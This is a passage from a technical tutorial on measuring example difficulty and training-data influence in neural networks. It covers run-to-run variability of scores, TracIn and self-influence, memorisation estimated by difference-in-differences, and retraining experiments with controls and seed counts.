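Looking at the photograph and its nearest neighbours can help identify a wrong label or a rare example. A low learning rate delays learning on most of the dataset, so the programmer would see many other examples learned late. Interference is harder to confirm without retraining the model, for instance with some of the sofa cats removed.

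### How scores vary between runs and networks

An example learned late in one run may be learned earlier in another, so it helps to check other runs before looking for a cause. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained 40 ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 and calculated scores including average margin, forgetting events and EL2N. They averaged each score over five runs, repeated this with another five, and compared the two rankings. Depending on the score, the median example moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the dataset. When they split the dataset into easy and hard halves, 5% to 20% of the examples were in different halves in the two rankings.

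This is compatible with the correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 that earlier studies found between networks, because individual examples can change rank a lot even when the correlation across the whole dataset is high. If the scores follow a bell curve and the correlation between two sets of scores is 0.98, an example near the middle typically moves by about 5% of the dataset, or 2,700 places in CIFAR-10.

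Using several scores doesn't solve the problem of variation between runs. Kwok and colleagues found that a single combination of the scores, with nearly equal weights, accounted for about 85% of their variation. This combined score varied between runs about as much as the individual scores. Some related scores, such as GraNd and EL2N, also tend to vary together between runs. If both flag an example in one run, that is weaker confirmation than if the example is flagged again in a second run.

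The network's design also affects an example's score. Kwok and colleagues trained 20 copies each of several ResNets and VGGs (an older design) and looked for images whose scores differed most between designs. For most types of score, the scores of just eight such images were enough to tell whether each test network was a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16. Using the eight least sensitive images instead was no better than chance. If a programmer uses a small network to find hard examples for a larger one, the overall ranking will probably carry over better than the rank of any particular image.

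Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, found similar instability in reinforcement learning for a language model. They counted a mathematics prompt as difficult if the model solved it in at most 10% of attempts. They measured agreement between two sets of difficult prompts by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. With 32 answers per prompt, sets from different training runs had an agreement of 0.75. Testing the same checkpoint twice gave an agreement of only 0.80, so about 81% of the disagreement between runs would have appeared without retraining.

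*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), however, reports that language models with 2 to 9 billion weights learned 300 test examples in a consistent order across ten runs, even when the runs used different samples of training data. Both findings can be true, because a broad order from easy to hard can be stable while many individual examples change places.

### How many runs a ranking needs

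The number of runs depends on how small a difference the programmer needs to detect. If an example's score has a standard deviation of s between runs, its average over R runs has a standard error of s/√R. For two examples whose true averages differ by g, a reasonable requirement is that g be at least twice the standard error of the difference. If their random variations are independent, this gives

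R ≥ 8(s/g)²

When the gap equals s, eight runs are enough. A gap of s/2 needs 32 runs, and a gap of s/10 needs 800. Neighbours in a ranking of 50,000 examples usually have much smaller gaps than that, so the exact order will never be stable with a practical number of runs. Going from 5 runs to 20 should halve the random error, but by Kwok and colleagues' figures, the median example would still move by roughly 750 to 2,500 places.

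A more useful goal is a stable list of suspicious examples. The programmer can divide the runs into two equal groups, compare the 500 most suspicious examples from each, and add runs until the two lists overlap enough for the purpose. Five runs may be plenty for choosing images to inspect by hand but too few to support claims about a particular image.

The way runs are combined also affects the result. From the same 292 candidate prompts and five runs, Chakma and colleagues kept 74 prompts when they dropped those that earned no reward in at least one run, and 228 when they dropped only those that never earned a reward in any run. Pooling the measurements and applying the cutoff once works better. With 128 answers per prompt, pooling gave an agreement of 0.88 between repeated evaluations, compared with 0.79 when the answers were split into four groups of 32 and a prompt had to count as difficult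 in all four.

### TracIn: adding up the effects of updates

Even a perfectly stable score doesn't show how training on an example affects the rest of the network's behaviour. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which estimates how much the updates from a training example z lowered the loss on another example z′.

Suppose training uses one example at a time. An update on z changes the weights from w_t to

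w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

where η_t is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. For a small step, the new loss on z′ is approximately its old loss plus its gradient times the change in the weights:

ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′) ≈ ℓ(w_t, z′) + ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · (w_{t+1} − w_t)

Substituting the update gives the drop in the loss on z′:

ℓ(w_t, z′) − ℓ(w_{t+1}, z′) ≈ η_t ∇ℓ(w_t, z′) · ∇ℓ(w_t, z)

Training on z helps with z′ if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and hurts if they point in opposing directions. TracIn adds up these products over all the updates that used z. With batches of b examples, it divides each product by b.

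Few programmers save the weights at every update, so the practical version uses k saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z, z′) = Σ η_i ∇ℓ(w_i, z) · ∇ℓ(w_i, z′)

Here is an invented case with three checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Learning rate | Product of gradients | Estimated drop in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Total | | | 0.32 |

The checkpoint version assumes that between checkpoints, training uses each example once and the learning rate stays constant. It also assumes that gradients at the checkpoint resemble those at the update. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. Garima and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients become tiny once training has converged.

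In a test on a handwritten-digit classifier, the changes in loss estimated by the small-step approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the real changes at individual steps, across 100 test images. This is good evidence that the formula describes single updates, but the experiment didn't test whether a network trained without z would do worse on z′.

The two questions can have different answers when a dataset contains near-copies. If it contains ten copies of an image, removing one may change almost nothing, because the network can learn the same thing from the other nine. TracIn would still credit each copy with part of the fall in loss. Both answers are valid, but TracIn's doesn't show what would happen if the programmer deleted one copy. Influence functions use the finished network's gradients and curvature to estimate the effect of removing an example. *Data Attribution in Adaptive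 Learning* (2026) makes the related point that, in practice, these estimates can track something other than the result of retraining without the example.

Influence scores also depend on chance. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from TracIn, influence functions and TRAK are inconsistent when only the order of the training data changes.

### What self-influence can detect

Setting z′ equal to z gives an example's self-influence, Σ η_i ‖∇ℓ(w_i, z)‖². This is closely related to GraNd, which uses the length of the same gradient at one stage of training. A mislabelled example tends to have high self-influence because its gradients stay large while the network has not yet fitted the label.

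Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to the incorrect class to which a trained network gave the highest probability. More than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the top 20% of the self-influence ranking, so more than 4,000 of the first 10,000 images were mislabelled, against 1,000 in a random selection. The mislabelled images near the top also varied by checkpoint, with more deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150.

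*A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) compares self-influence with three scores based on each example's influence on a clean validation set. It computes all four with TracIn on three image datasets and three tabular datasets. Self-influence was best at finding randomly scattered label errors, but it did worse when errors were rare or affected only one class. The worst score added up an example's influence on all validation examples, so helpful and harmful effects could cancel out.

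They also added anomalies to the training data. For instance, they put clothing pictures into a set of handwritten digits and labeled them all as one digit. None of the four scores could separate these pictures from the digits, although the network classified all of them as that digit. This is probably because clothing looks so different from digits that the network learned the label quickly, after which the gradients were small. The scores also failed to find images with altered brightness or added stripes.

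When its scores were added up over training, self-influence found the examples of rare classes in a tabular dataset with two classes, but its F1 score was close to zero in two datasets with more classes. When Myrtakis and colleagues looked at each epoch separately, self-influence found all the rare examples in one of those two datasets at the first epoch, and its F1 score started at about 0.6 in the other. Anyone looking for anomalies should therefore keep the scores for each epoch, and shouldn't take a low total as evidence that an example is normal.

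### Influence depends on when training uses an example

TracIn adds up the immediate effects of updates, but later training can undo or replace what an early update taught. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, estimate what would happen to the final loss if a single step s left out the example z and everything else in the run, including the order of the data, stayed the same. Their approximation is

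change in final loss ≈ η_s ∇ℓ(θ_T, z′) · [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − η_{s+1}H_{s+1})] ∇ℓ(θ_s, z)

Here θ_s and θ_T are the weights at step s and at the end of training, I is the identity matrix, and H_k describes the curvature of the loss at step k. A positive result means leaving out z would raise the loss on z′, so z was helpful.

The brackets carry the effect of the missing update through all later steps. If a network has a single weight, each bracket is a number. If that number is 0.99 at every step, 37% of the original effect remains after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500. With many weights, the effect fades fastest when later examples have similar gradients. For example, an early text about quantum computing has little lasting influence if the model is later trained on many others on the subject, but more if it is trained on hardly any.

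Wang and colleagues call everything in the formula except the final gradient of z′ the example's data value embedding. They calculate it once, working backwards from the last training step, and can then estimate the example's influence on any z′ with one dot product. For a Pythia model with 410 million weights, trained on 1% of its usual training text, the compressed embeddings took up 171 GB.

The estimates were tested by training a small MNIST classifier repeatedly, leaving out one example each time and keeping the batch order the same. They had a high rank correlation with the real changes in loss, whether the example was left out of only the last epoch or all of them. Ordinary influence functions correlated very weakly with those changes. They also give an example the same score in both cases, because they use only the finished network.

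In the Pythia run, average influence was briefly very high at the start, dropped for a long stretch, then rose gradually towards the end. Wang and colleagues tested this pattern by selecting training batches whose gradients agreed with those of validation text, either throughout training or only at certain stages. Selecting during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting all the time. Selecting only during the opening period, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the benefit. This is much better evidence than the influence curve alone, because the researchers changed the data and measured the result.

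The formula's main limitation is that it assumes plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's updates, so Wang and colleagues treat their estimate as a proxy. A programmer should still test the estimate by retraining before relying on it for a single example.

### Difference-in-differences: comparing with unseen examples

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, but its saved checkpoints can sometimes provide a comparison group. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorisation as the effect that training on a text has on the model's ability to predict it. They estimate this effect with difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares how much two groups change over time.

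Suppose a model trains on a group of texts between two checkpoints, and a similar group stays unseen. These are the average log-probabilities of the texts, where higher is better:

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on | −3.0 | −2.2 | +0.8 |
| Unseen | −3.1 | −2.6 | +0.5 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.4 | **+0.3** |

The unseen texts improved by 0.5 because the model got better at predicting text in general. If the trained-on texts would also have improved by 0.5 without being trained on, the estimated effect of training on them is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Looking only at the trained-on texts would give 0.8. Comparing the two groups only after training would give 0.4, which includes the 0.1 by which the trained-on texts were already ahead.

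The estimate depends on two assumptions. The "parallel trends" assumption is that both groups would have improved equally, on average, without the training, even if they started at different levels. If the trained-on texts were easier to learn and would have improved by 0.6 anyway, the real effect would be only 0.2. The "no anticipation" assumption is that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This assumption would fail in a second epoch, because the model would already have trained on the same texts.

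Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, using checkpoints taken every 1,000 steps during the first epoch. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. Initial memorisation was stronger for texts that appeared early in training, but by the end of the epoch, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. The pattern in the 12-billion-weight model could be predicted from models with as few as 410 million weights.

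Lesci and colleagues suggest that a high learning rate makes the model learn new texts strongly and overwrite old ones, while a low rate late in training preserves them. This is plausible, but the learning rate and the position in training changed together, so separating their effects would require training with a different schedule. An earlier study of the same models found no effect of position, which Lesci and colleagues think may be because it used different measures and statistics.

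For debugging, the bigger limitation is that the method estimates the average effect of a group of texts, not the effect of any one text. It also measures only how training on the texts changes predictions of those same texts, so a programmer needs another test to learn whether the texts caused a failure on a different input.

### Testing a cause by retraining

Retraining tests a cause directly, but a single retrained network can be misleading. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained a ResNet-9 on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds for each half, and recorded the margins of 2,000 images. For the median image, the variance between seeds was 3.43 times the variance between halves. The seed therefore affected the margin more than the choice of 25,000 training images did, and the effect of a single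 training image would normally be far smaller still.

Seed noise also makes influence methods look worse than they are. A common test, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the results of retraining on many subsets. If λ is the ratio of seed variance to data variance, averaging over R seeds gives an expected correlation of approximately

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

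The ratio was 0.19 for BERT, a language model fine-tuned on a question-answering task, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The table shows what a perfect method would score:

| Model and data | λ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, questions | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

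Vary and colleagues show how to correct for seed noise with only two seeds per subset. They estimate the seed variance as half the average squared difference between the paired results. Averaging two runs halves this variance, so they subtract half of it from the variance of the pairs' averages and recalculate the correlation. This reproduces the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer training runs. The correction is for judging an influence method over many subsets. Comparing two versions of one dataset still requires enough runs to detect the difference.

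Here is how a programmer could test the suspicion that 200 cats labelled "dog" make a CIFAR-10 classifier mistake cats for dogs:

1. **Form a hypothesis.** Write down the expected result before retraining, such as fewer test cats classified as dogs.
2. **Change the data.** Make one training set with the 200 labels corrected and another with the 200 images removed.
3. **Add a control.** Make a third set by removing 200 random images labelled "dog", with a new random choice for each seed.
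4. **Retrain over several seeds.** Train on the original data and all three altered sets, with the same settings throughout.
5. **Compare the results.** Compare removal of the suspects with random removal, as well as with the original data.

The control is necessary because removing any images labelled "dog" may make the network less inclined to predict "dog". These invented results are averages over five seeds:

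| Training set | Test cats classified as dogs |
|---|---|
| Original | 120 |
| 200 random "dog" images removed | 114 |
| 200 suspects removed | 92 |
| 200 suspects relabelled | 88 |

Removing the suspects prevents 28 errors and random removal prevents 6, so choosing the suspects accounts for about 22. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10, the standard error of this difference is 10 × √(2/5), or 6.3. The effect is 3.5 times its standard error, strong evidence that the suspects contributed to the failure. The 88 errors that remain after relabelling must have other causes.

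To separate the effect of wrong labels from that of general difficulty, the programmer could add another control that removes 200 correctly labelled images with equally low average margins. If that helps just as much, the wrong labels may not explain the improvement. The programmer should also measure the final result on images that were not used to choose the suspects.

The number of seeds needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 16(s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation between seeds. If s is 10, detecting a difference of 22 errors takes about four runs per version, a difference of 10 takes 16, and a difference of 5 takes 64. At 35 minutes per ResNet-18 run, the experiment above would take about 12 hours. Testing a single image this way would usually be impractical, so it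 makes sense to test groups of images that share a suspected fault.

Chakma and colleagues used a similar control for their difficult prompts. They compared two filters, one that removed about 5% of the usable training signal and one that removed about 28%. They trained five seeds with each filter and compared the results with those from removing the same number of prompts at random. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, which was too small for the experiment to measure reliably. A large change in which examples count as difficult therefore doesn't necessarily produce a large change in the trained model.

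Averages can also hide an effect. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how the data change the distribution of results across training runs, and find examples that alter it drastically without necessarily changing the mean. For instance, a network might make about 120 errors in every run before a change to the data, then 90 in half the runs and 150 in the other half. The average would still be about 120, so the programmer should also look at the result of each run.
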